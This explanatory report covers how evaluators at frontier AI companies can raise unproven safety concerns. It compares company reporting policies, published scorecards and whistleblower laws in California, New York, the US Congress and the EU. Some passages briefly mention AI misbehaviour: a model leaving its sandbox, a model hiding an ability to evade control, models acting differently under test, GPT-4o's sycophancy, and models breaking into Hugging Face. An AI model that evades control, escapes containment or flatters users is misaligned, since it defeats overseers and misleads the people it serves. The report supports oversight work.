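In a late 2025 Future of Life Institute survey, Anthropic said its whistleblowing policy covered credible safety concerns even without a violation of a specific policy. The RSP policy it published soon afterwards doesn't cover such concerns. The survey answer could still be accurate, because Anthropic told outsiders that other internal policies dealt with other matters. AIWI noted in December 2025 that those policies weren't yet public, and the Future of Life Institute's 2026 comparison lists only the RSP policy.

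On its Transparency Hub, updated on 23 July 2026, Anthropic describes three channels for safety concerns: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services, the anonymous channel for RSP breaches, and a general forum where employees can share concerns and suggest safety improvements. Anthropic says confidentiality protections let staff report without fear of retaliation.

The forum is the obvious place for an unproven concern, but Anthropic describes it on the hub in a single phrase, without explaining who reads it, whether anyone must reply, or whether a concern raised in it can delay a launch. Employees may know all this, but an outsider can't tell whether the forum works more like a suggestion box or like the NRC's non-concurrence process.

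### The distressed-user concern at each company

In the invented example about distressed users, Ruth Haldane, the head of behaviour testing, agreed to a larger test. Suppose she had instead replied on 6 May that the existing safety tests were enough, with the launch review due on 12 May.

The concern clearly fits OpenAI's definition, and the tester could write to Compliance the same day. Compliance would consult experts, who might find that Haldane had the authority to decide, had read the tester's record and had given a reason. The review could then close without anyone running the 200 scripts. Even if OpenAI's 30-day promise applied to safety concerns, the update could come as late as 5 June, 24 days after the launch review.

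She would do better to write her report around the question Compliance asks. If she writes "The model is unsafe", she invites the reply that Haldane has already considered this. She could instead write "The launch review has not been told that no user argues back in any of our tests", which identifies missing information that Compliance can check in an afternoon. Compliance could then make sure the people approving the launch know about the gap. They might still go ahead, but they could no longer treat the perfect score as evidence about users who argue.

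SAG deals mainly with severe risks, so it probably wouldn't take the case. The case is more likely to go to senior leaders, some of whom may also be responsible for the launch.

At Anthropic, the tester would be asked to name the violation and couldn't, because the RSP doesn't cover harm to individual users. Her best option would be the general forum, where her record could lead to a test if someone with authority took it up. If nobody did, Anthropic's published rules don't include a next step for her.

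The result would be different for a concern about sabotage. Suppose an Anthropic evaluator thinks that a risk report relies on a weak test and says so in the internal feedback. If the executives read her comment and disagree, they have followed the RSP, so she has no breach to report, and the policy gives her no way to appeal. If they leave her comment out of the feedback they send to the board, she can report that, because the RSP requires them to pass it on.

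### Outside evaluators and anonymous reports

Both policies may cover some evaluators who are not employees. OpenAI's policy covers its extended workforce and "anyone else providing services" to the company, which should include a paid testing firm. It is less clear whether the policy covers a government tester or an academic who works without a contract. AIWI thought Anthropic's policy seemed to cover research partners and evaluation organisations, but planned to ask the company which ones.

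An outside evaluator can often raise her concern in her own report to the company, without using the internal reporting channel. The channel matters more if she thinks someone has changed her findings or kept them from the people deciding on the launch.

Anonymity also works less well for evaluators than for most other staff. OpenAI writes that it can't use the Integrity Line's metadata to identify a reporter, and that it can send her questions while she stays anonymous. But the content of a good report may identify her. If only five people have tested how a model treats distressed users, a reader has a one-in-five chance of guessing who wrote the report, and attaching her 40 transcripts would identify her.

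A tester who reports anonymously can leave out the transcripts to avoid being identified, but then reviewers have less evidence for a concern that already has little. Anonymity does almost nothing for a tester who has already raised the concern with her manager. It is more useful to someone who has noticed that a colleague's concern has disappeared from a document, because several people might have noticed the same thing.

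### How AIWI and the Future of Life Institute judged the policies

AIWI had assessed OpenAI's first published policy, a three-page document from October 2024, and sent the company 13 recommendations. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the new 13-page version significantly or partly met eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. It called the policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company had published. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived, so AIWI can't claim credit for all the changes.

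AIWI welcomed the separate category for AI safety concerns and the larger role for Compliance, since it had worried that company lawyers handled too much of the process. It found no way to appeal the outcome. It also couldn't tell how independent Compliance is of the legal department and executives, or whether the experts who advise on safety concerns come from inside OpenAI. It listed some duties under California's frontier AI law that the policy doesn't mention, such as monthly updates to certain whistleblowers.

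In its preliminary assessment, AIWI counted the two-day acknowledgement and the 30-day update among the major improvements, without mentioning that OpenAI promises them only for reports of misconduct. This detail is easy to miss in a 13-page policy, but an evaluator who relied on the assessment when reporting another kind of concern could wrongly expect a reply within those times.

The Future of Life Institute scored each company's arrangements from 0 to 10 on 29 items, grouped the items into five categories, and averaged the category scores. Anthropic got 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The differences among the top three are too small to mean much, because they depend on debatable scores for single items.

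OpenAI, for example, received full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months. If those two items had scored zero, as they arguably should for safety concerns, its overall score would have been about 4.6. OpenAI also received zero for anonymous two-way communication, although its policy describes this and it had scored 10 on the item in late 2025. Restoring that 10 would then raise the overall score to about 4.8.

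The institute also gave credit for rules that the public can't read. It scored Google largely on the company's own survey answers, and Google got almost the same score as Anthropic, whose RSP policy is public. A company can describe a private policy generously in a survey, but readers can find the gaps in a published one. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) last scored Anthropic, before the RSP policy was published, it gave the company 10 for protecting responsible disclosures to the media, but it lowered that score to zero once it had the policy.

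### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the rest

AIWI began a campaign in July 2025 to persuade AI companies to publish their reporting policies. It had more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees and legal scholars. OpenAI had already published its policy, after a controversy over agreements that restricted criticism by former staff. Anthropic published its policy during the campaign. The table shows the other companies' progress as of June 2026. Where a policy isn't public, the entries rely on what the company told the Future of Life Institute.

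| Company | Public policy | Concern that breaks no rule | Deadline for answering it | Score, late 2025 → mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Covered | None | 4.8 → 5.4 |
| Anthropic | Only for RSP breaches | Not in the public policy; company says covered | None published | 4.7 → 5.7 |
| Google | Code of conduct only | Company says covered | Company says 7 days to acknowledge, 90 for an outcome | 4.9 → 5.6 |
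| Meta | No; AI protocol in development | Planned for catastrophic dangers | None published | 2.2 → 4.7 |
| xAI | No | Company listed only breaches of law | None | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Code of ethics only | Not mentioned | None published | 0.5 → 0.5 |
| Mistral | No; company says it has one | Unknown | Unknown | Not scored → 0.5 |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai | No | Unknown | Unknown | 0 → 0 |

Google's answers describe the best arrangements for an unproven concern, including deadlines and a right to go to regulators if the company misses them. But the institute gave Google a zero on whether it acknowledges reports within seven days, so it may not have found the answer convincing. Outsiders can't resolve this without seeing the policy.

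Google DeepMind's employment contracts have since raised further doubts. In November 2026, the Washington Post reported that staff in Britain had found clauses forbidding them to criticise Google for life, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had resigned in October, published the clause from an agreement he signed in 2024 and wrote that it made no exception for legally protected disclosures. In the institute's survey a year earlier, Google had said that its clauses limited only public statements and explicitly left staff free to talk internally or to regulators. The exception may appear in another document, but a worried employee might read only the agreement she signed.

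Kirsch says he first objected through a formal protected disclosure in September, and nothing changed. He published the clause on 21 October, the same day that another former employee, Sofia Liguori, criticised it on the BBC. Nine days later, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. This is one person's account, and the dispute was over contracts rather than an AI model, but colleagues who followed it could reasonably conclude that publicity works better than the internal channel.

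Google has also removed the restriction on former employees from new hires' contracts. Existing contracts still contain it, and NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that current staff want it removed from those too. A promise not to enforce it gives them less certainty than removing it would, because a later executive could change the policy.

Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it has a whistleblower policy and was developing a separate protocol for AI risks. The protocol will let staff report, anonymously if they wish, breaches of Meta's safety framework or a specific, substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Reports will go to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, among others. A chatbot that gives in to distressed users would probably not count as a catastrophic risk, so the tester's concern would get about as far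 as it would at Anthropic.

Meta's score more than doubled in half a year, but part of the rise may come from better information, since Meta answered the 2026 survey and its answers don't appear in the previous one. The institute thinks Meta's conduct undermines its policies. Meta obtained an arbitration ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from promoting her memoir about the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Her book isn't about AI testing, but an evaluator at Meta might still wonder how the company would treat them.

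At xAI, a tester with an unproven concern has very little to rely on. In late 2025 the company listed only legal violations as covered, and named managers, lawyers and human resources to receive internal reports. It has also stated that employees may tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, a standard that few doubts about an untested behaviour would meet.

### Whether anyone uses the channels

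No leading AI company regularly publishes how many reports it receives or what happens to them. The Future of Life Institute gave all nine companies zero for measuring how well their reporting systems work. AIWI reports that Anthropic once informally shared some information about the use of its channel during a review with METR. Anthropic also commits in its published policy to monitoring and reviewing its compliance, which AIWI considers a first among frontier AI companies, but it hasn't promised to publish the results.

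Companies elsewhere commonly publish statistics on whistleblowing. AIWI cites a study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54 per cent did so. AIWI also interviewed current and former AI company insiders and found that many didn't know about their company's reporting system or didn't understand it. One former insider said that managers automatically learned when someone took the training on it. AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed, so this is weak evidence about how common such problems are.

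Under the institute's suggested standard for a healthy reporting culture, at least 70 per cent of staff should agree in an anonymous survey that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and there should have been no credible case of retaliation in the past two years. The NRC would have come close to meeting the first requirement, with 69 per cent of staff willing to use its formal dissent programmes, though staff there were asked a different question.

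It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has retaliated against an employee for raising concerns. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature for ChatGPT. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination. The public record doesn't show whether her objection played a part, and employees who know only what is public may draw their own conclusions.

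Some advisers think that staff should avoid internal channels altogether. AIWI quotes such advice from the National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, and points out that 95 per cent of the retaliation cases documented by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, involved people who had first reported internally. That number is less striking than it looks, because most whistleblowers start inside the company. Among people who received SEC awards in 2021, about 75 per cent had done so. If the same share applied to whistleblowers in general, those who reported internally would have suffered retaliation about six times as often as those who didn't:

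$$\frac{0.95/0.75}{0.05/0.25}\approx 6.3$$

A sixfold difference is still large, but the two percentages describe different groups, and award winners are not typical whistleblowers. A company also can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. These people were mostly reporting suspected violations of financial law, and such a report threatens a manager far more than a request for another test does.

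The internal channel may be the only one fast enough for an evaluator who wants to affect a launch next week. AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern, which is sensible if the evaluator expects a dispute. Doing this for every doubt about a test would be excessive, and if testers felt they needed a lawyer first, the company would hear very few of their doubts.

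Published figures would help staff judge these risks. The total number of reports would be as hard to interpret as the NRC's count of non-concurrences. Staff would learn more from how many safety concerns the company received before a launch, how many it answered in time, and how many led to a new test, a delay or a smaller release. If staff made only three or four reports in a year, the details could reveal who made them, so the company might have to combine several years. Anthropic already prepares quarterly updates for its board, so it could probably publish yearly figures with little extra work.

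## Legal protection for a concern without proof

A company's promise not to punish people who raise concerns may not be enforceable in court. AIWI points out that internal policies create enforceable rights only if they explicitly grant them and the employment contract doesn't disclaim them. US technology companies usually employ people "at will", so they can dismiss someone without giving a reason. An evaluator who fears retaliation therefore needs to know what the law protects. That depends on where she works and on details that a lawyer would have to check, so nothing that follows is legal advice.

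Whistleblower laws generally require a reasonable belief rather than proof, but most limit what that belief can be about. An evaluator with an unproven concern is more likely to go unprotected because of the concern's subject than because she has too little evidence.

### What an evaluator must believe in California

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its whistleblower chapter, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents". These include harm from a catastrophic risk and injuries caused by loss of control of a model. The protection clearly covers an employee who tests models for weapons knowledge or sabotage, but probably not one who tests a chatbot's personality.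 Freelancers and the staff of outside testing organisations are not the developer's employees. Late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" one of two things. The first is that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control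 of its developer or user.

The evaluator needs reasonable cause to believe there is a danger, but because danger is a matter of risk, she doesn't have to think a disaster is likely. If she has good grounds to estimate a 5 per cent chance that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, she could argue that this is a material risk. SB 53 sets no percentage, though, so a court might disagree.

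She can also report a violation of SB 53's transparency rules. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Suppose a company announces that its tests show its model can't help with biological weapons, but the evaluator knows that the tests never covered the most worrying viruses. She can report the statement as possibly misleading without showing that the model is dangerous. The company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

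The table shows how these rules apply to the main kinds of unproven concern when the evaluator is a covered employee and reports the concern to someone on the law's list. The entries are judgements based on the law's wording, since courts have had little time to interpret it.

| Concern | SB 53 would probably protect | SB 53 would probably not protect |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tested for the fault | She has specific grounds to think that groups of agents could carry out a major cyberattack | She fears that a chatbot gives in to distressed users who argue |
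| A test measures the wrong thing | The company's public claim about weapons risk relies on a test whose grading she knows to be unreliable | A count of refusals makes a chatbot look kinder than it is |
| The model may recognise tests | She has signs that this model hides an ability to evade control | She thinks any recent model might behave differently in real use |
| Something odd happened, or the model feels wrong | The model left its sandbox, and she can explain how that could lead to mass harm | The model feels "slightly off" |
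| Testing was rushed | The company skipped a check that its published framework requires | The team was exhausted but completed every required check |

The distressed-user concern doesn't qualify for protection even if the chatbot might contribute to a hundred deaths, because those deaths would probably happen in separate incidents and encouraging someone to stop taking medicine isn't among the listed kinds of conduct. OpenAI's testers would have had the same difficulty if they had reported GPT-4o's sycophancy under such a law in April 2025.

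### Who can receive the report

SB 53 protects reports to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include journalists or California's Office of Emergency Services, although SB 53 requires that office to set up a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents. An evaluator who used that channel might therefore have less protection than one who went to the Attorney General.

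California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, may fill some of the gaps. It covers employees in any job and reports to any government or law enforcement agency. But Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021) shows that an employee needs reasonable cause to believe the information discloses a violation of the law. The legislature last amended the section in 2023, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5* (2026), and SB 53 leaves it in force. A personality tester could use it to report that her company had broken SB 53, but not to report a danger that no law forbids.

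Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. To use it, a covered employee needs only to believe "in good faith" that the information shows a catastrophic danger or a violation. This is probably an easier standard than reasonable cause, because lawyers usually take good faith to mean honesty. An honest but poorly founded report could therefore qualify for the channel and still not protect its author from retaliation.

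The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and what it has done, so the first update may come after the launch, as it could under OpenAI's 30-day promise. The company must also share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but not with an officer or director accused in the report. From January 2027, the Attorney General must send the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised information about the disclosures the office has reviewed. These annual reports may give outsiders their first regular figures on whistleblowing at AI companies.

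If a covered employee sues over retaliation, she must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to what the company did to her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees from speaking up.

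An executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 flatly denies the company's allegation against her, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). SB 53's rules on proof would help in a dispute like this if it concerned a catastrophic risk. They wouldn't have helped her, because her objections concerned a planned erotica feature and child safety, which are almost certainly not catastrophic risks under the law.

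### New York and Illinois

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, covers an employee who reasonably believes that her employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. She doesn't have to identify a broken law or a possible catastrophe. Before going to a public body, she must normally make a good-faith effort to tell her employer, but there are exceptions, such as when the danger is imminent and serious. The law also covers former employees and some independent contractors.

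According to Sayidali and colleagues, most states protect only reports of legal violations, and New York is the exception. Illinois appears to be another exception. Since January 2025, its general whistleblower act has covered employees who believe in good faith that a practice poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety.

Courts have interpreted that phrase in cases about federal employees, which give evaluators some idea of what to write. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*, the chief of the US Park Police had warned that staff shortages were endangering the public. The federal appeals court considered how likely, how soon and how serious the harm was. A vague or remote danger isn't enough. "The model is too soft with people who are upset" would probably fail this test. The evaluator's full record, which lists 14 failures in 40 conversations and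 names the harm, would have a much better chance. However, state courts don't have to follow a federal court's reading of a different statute.

In September 2026, New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, opened a confidential portal for workers to report unsafe conduct by AI companies (Laguerre, 2026, *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available*). Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* lists the laws her office could enforce, including New York's RAISE Act. From 1 January 2027, that act will require large AI developers to disclose their safety measures and promptly report safety incidents. It doesn't appear to have a whistleblower chapter like SB 53's, but once its duties apply, an employee who reasonably believes that her company has broken them could rely on section 740.

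### Federal law and the bill in Congress

No general federal law protects private-sector employees who report that an AI model is dangerous. Federal protections mostly cover reports about particular subjects, such as fraud against shareholders, and can depend on where the employee reports first. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. The case involved a vice president who lost his job after telling senior management, but not the SEC, about suspected breaches of securities law.

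An older law, Sarbanes-Oxley, may still protect someone who reports only internally if she works for a public company. The Supreme Court has extended that law to employees of public companies' contractors. But both laws are about securities, so they help an evaluator only in cases such as a company misleading its investors about how it tests its models. Such a case is plausible, since the SEC has settled charges against two investment advisers for exaggerating their use of AI, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

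The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with members of both parties, would protect much more. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report a violation of federal law in the development or use of AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Reports to a supervisor, a regulator, the Attorney General or Congress would all count.

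The bill doesn't require proof of wrongdoing. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, describes the standard as good faith, but the text requires a reasonable belief, so an honest belief might not be enough. The distressed-user concern would have a fair chance of protection because the bill sets no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues raise the question of whether current law would have protected an employee who warned the government before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and the answer is unclear. SB 53 would have covered the warning only if the employee had reasonable cause to expect a catastrophic danger, while the bill would also cover smaller dangers.

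The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" could still cause problems for whistleblowers. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, argue that a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, and that the company could cite even a cosmetic response in its defence. This may overstate the burden, because the bill also protects reports of conduct that the person *reasonably believes* to be a violation, so a whistleblower could keep her protection even if she was wrong about the response.

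The phrase is harder to apply to a first warning. When an evaluator tells her test lead about a danger that nobody else has noticed, it is hard to say that the company has failed to respond, because it hasn't yet had a chance to. The earliest warning could therefore have the weakest protection, even though it gives the company the most time to act before a launch. Gitau and colleagues recommend deleting the phrase, which would also solve this problem.

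Under the bill, a successful whistleblower could get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The bill doesn't mention shares, so a court might or might not count them as pay. According to self-reported data that Gitau and colleagues cite, engineers at Anthropic have a median total pay of about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57 per cent, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000, is in shares. The bill also has no specific protections for the many AI researchers whose visas depend on their employer.

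Congress had not passed the bill by late 2026. Twenty-two groups had written to the chair of the responsible committee in support of the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Legal 500 described it as still pending on 5 November.

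The midterm elections that month gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so supporters would have to reintroduce this one. It has Democratic as well as Republican sponsors, which should make that easier.

### Reasonable suspicions in the European Union

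EU law comes closest to protecting an unproven concern. Directive 2019/1937 covers reports of "reasonable suspicions" about breaches that have happened or are very likely to happen. The whistleblower must have had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true when she reported it. According to the directive's introduction, people who raise reasonable concerns deserve protection even without positive evidence, but rumours and hearsay don't qualify.

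The concern must still be about a breach of EU law in one of the areas that the directive covers. An act that defeats the purpose of a rule can count as a breach even if it isn't strictly unlawful. From August 2026, the directive also covers breaches of the EU's AI Act. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out state-of-the-art evaluations and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. An evaluator who thinks that a company's tests have a serious gap could therefore argue that the gap is itself a breach, before anyone knows whether the model is dangerous. Systemic risks can include widespread harm to public health, so the same argument might cover the distressed-user concern. The EU's 2026 Omnibus law postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk systems, so for now an evaluator will find it harder to base a report on those.

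In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened an online tool that accepts anonymous reports. Gitau and colleagues, two of whom advised on the tool, call it the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI. A whistleblower can go to an authority without reporting internally first. The directive also protects some public disclosures, such as when she has reported to an authority that took no appropriate action in time, or when she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public.

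US law gives private-sector employees far less protection for going to the press, and Grassley's bill would not change that. Government employees can have more protection, as in the case of Chambers, who had given her warning about the Park Police to the *Washington Post*.

The directive takes effect through the national laws of EU countries, so an evaluator in San Francisco probably can't rely on it. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy reflects this difference, as AIWI found that the policy's rules on consent to sharing information about a reporter's identity appear only in the EU appendix.

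### Contracts that keep people silent

Even an employee with legal protection may stay silent because of an agreement she has signed. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company, risking nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. After press coverage, OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't take back their vested equity, and it released most of them from the non-disparagement terms.

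In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories weren't yet regulated. They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked them not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels fail.

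The next month, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to waive their right to government whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits companies from trying to impede communication with the SEC, even if the attempt fails. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. It published its first Raising Concerns Policy that October. Grassley, who had received a copy of the complaint, introduced his bill ten months after the complaint became public.

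SB 53 forbids developers to make or enforce contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. Grassley's bill would make it impossible to sign away the rights it creates. Gitau and colleagues point out that these protections help only people who know their rights and are willing to risk a dispute, because someone who believes her contract forbids a report may never make one. They recommend a ban on deterring reports, modelled on Rule 21F-17. The dispute over Google DeepMind's contracts illustrates the problem.

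### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators have weaker legal protection than employees, although they sometimes find what a company's own tests missed. SB 53 protects employees only. Grassley's bill would cover a freelance tester whom an AI company pays directly, but it is much less likely to help someone who works for a separate testing organisation. Gitau and colleagues explain that this person has a contract with her own organisation but none with the AI company she wants to report.

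An AI company can't dismiss another organisation's employee, but it can retaliate by ending the organisation's access to its models or pressing it to move her to other work. Gitau and colleagues propose extending the bill to cover anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, and retaliation by any organisation that can influence the person's work under a contract. This would be a large improvement, though a court might find it hard to tell retaliation from an ordinary decision to choose another tester.

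The EU's directive already provides some of this. It covers breaches at an organisation the whistleblower has dealt with through her work, and it also protects people who work for contractors and organisations connected with the whistleblower. She generally isn't liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she reasonably believes the disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach.

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act gives employees and contractors a narrower exception. They can disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An evaluator who suspects that a company has misreported her results to a regulator could probably use this exception. If she thinks the tests were too easy, she may have no suspected violation to report. She should ask a lawyer what she can say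 before she hands over any documents.

### Whether to report internally first

OpenAI's preference for ordinary internal discussions has some merit even for whistleblowers. AIWI cites evidence that well-run internal systems reduce misconduct and help companies notice risks early. It also expects AI staff to report internally first at least as often as other whistleblowers do, because regulators know much less about the technology than the companies do.

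Whistleblower lawyers reply with figures on retaliation, which are hard to trace. AIWI said that 95 per cent of retaliation cases began with an internal report, and attributed the figure to the SEC. A month later, it cited research by Kohn and colleagues for a similar claim, that internal whistleblowers account for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Stephen Kohn is a lawyer for SEC whistleblowers and leads the National Whistleblower Center, which advises against internal channels. His roles don't make the figure wrong, but neither version shows how many people reported internally and suffered no retaliation.

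The risk depends heavily on that missing number. If a share *q* of all reporters start inside the company, and those people make up 95 per cent of the retaliation cases, the ratio of their risk to everyone else's is

$$\frac{0.95/q}{0.05/(1-q)}=\frac{19(1-q)}{q}$$

The earlier estimate of a sixfold risk took *q* to be 75 per cent, the share among people who won SEC awards. Everyone in that group eventually went to the SEC, so it excludes people who reported only to their company, and the true share is probably higher. If it is 95 per cent, the two groups face the same risk. If it is 98 per cent, internal reporters face about 0.4 times the risk of the others. The lawyers' figures therefore can't show that internal reporting is more dangerous.

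The lawyers' other warnings don't depend on these statistics. A company's lawyers work for the company, so they must act in its interest and have no duty to pass a complaint on to the government. AIWI adds that the company may later claim attorney–client privilege over discussions of the report, which could make retaliation harder to prove. *Digital Realty* gives someone with evidence of securities fraud another reason to tell the SEC before she tells her employer, or at the same time.

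Most unproven concerns about a launch are better raised internally first. Only the company can run the missing test or delay the launch, and a regulator is unlikely to act within a week on a doubt that nobody has investigated. The case for going outside the company is stronger if the evaluator thinks that managers are hiding results, or if she would have to report to the people she is accusing. AIWI suggests asking whether senior managers already know about the problem, whether fixing it would hurt them commercially, and how the company has treated others who spoke up.

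### Advice before disclosure

An evaluator can consult an independent lawyer without reporting anything. The lawyer can tell her which laws apply, read her confidentiality and equity agreements, and suggest how to document the concern without breaking them. The conversation is normally confidential. AIWI keeps a list of organisations and lawyers, some of whom work for free. Copying company files for the meeting is risky, because the company might treat it as misconduct even if the report is lawful.

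A lawyer usually can't tell the tester in the invented example whether her technical worry makes sense. AIWI offers a service for this called Third Opinion. An insider at an AI company asks a question anonymously on a secure platform, without revealing confidential information. The insider and AIWI together choose independent experts to answer it. The tester could ask, "Would a test made up of single messages detect a chatbot that gives bad advice after a user argues back?" She wouldn't have to name the company or describe the model.

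The answer could keep her from escalating a mistaken concern, or give her a better argument to take to her test lead. It might also help her show that her belief was reasonable if she later reports the problem. But experts who can't see the model can judge only the reasoning she gives them, and a question about an unusual fault may reveal which company she works for. The service is more useful for questions about how to interpret a test than for questions about a single strange event, which experts often can't understand without confidential details.
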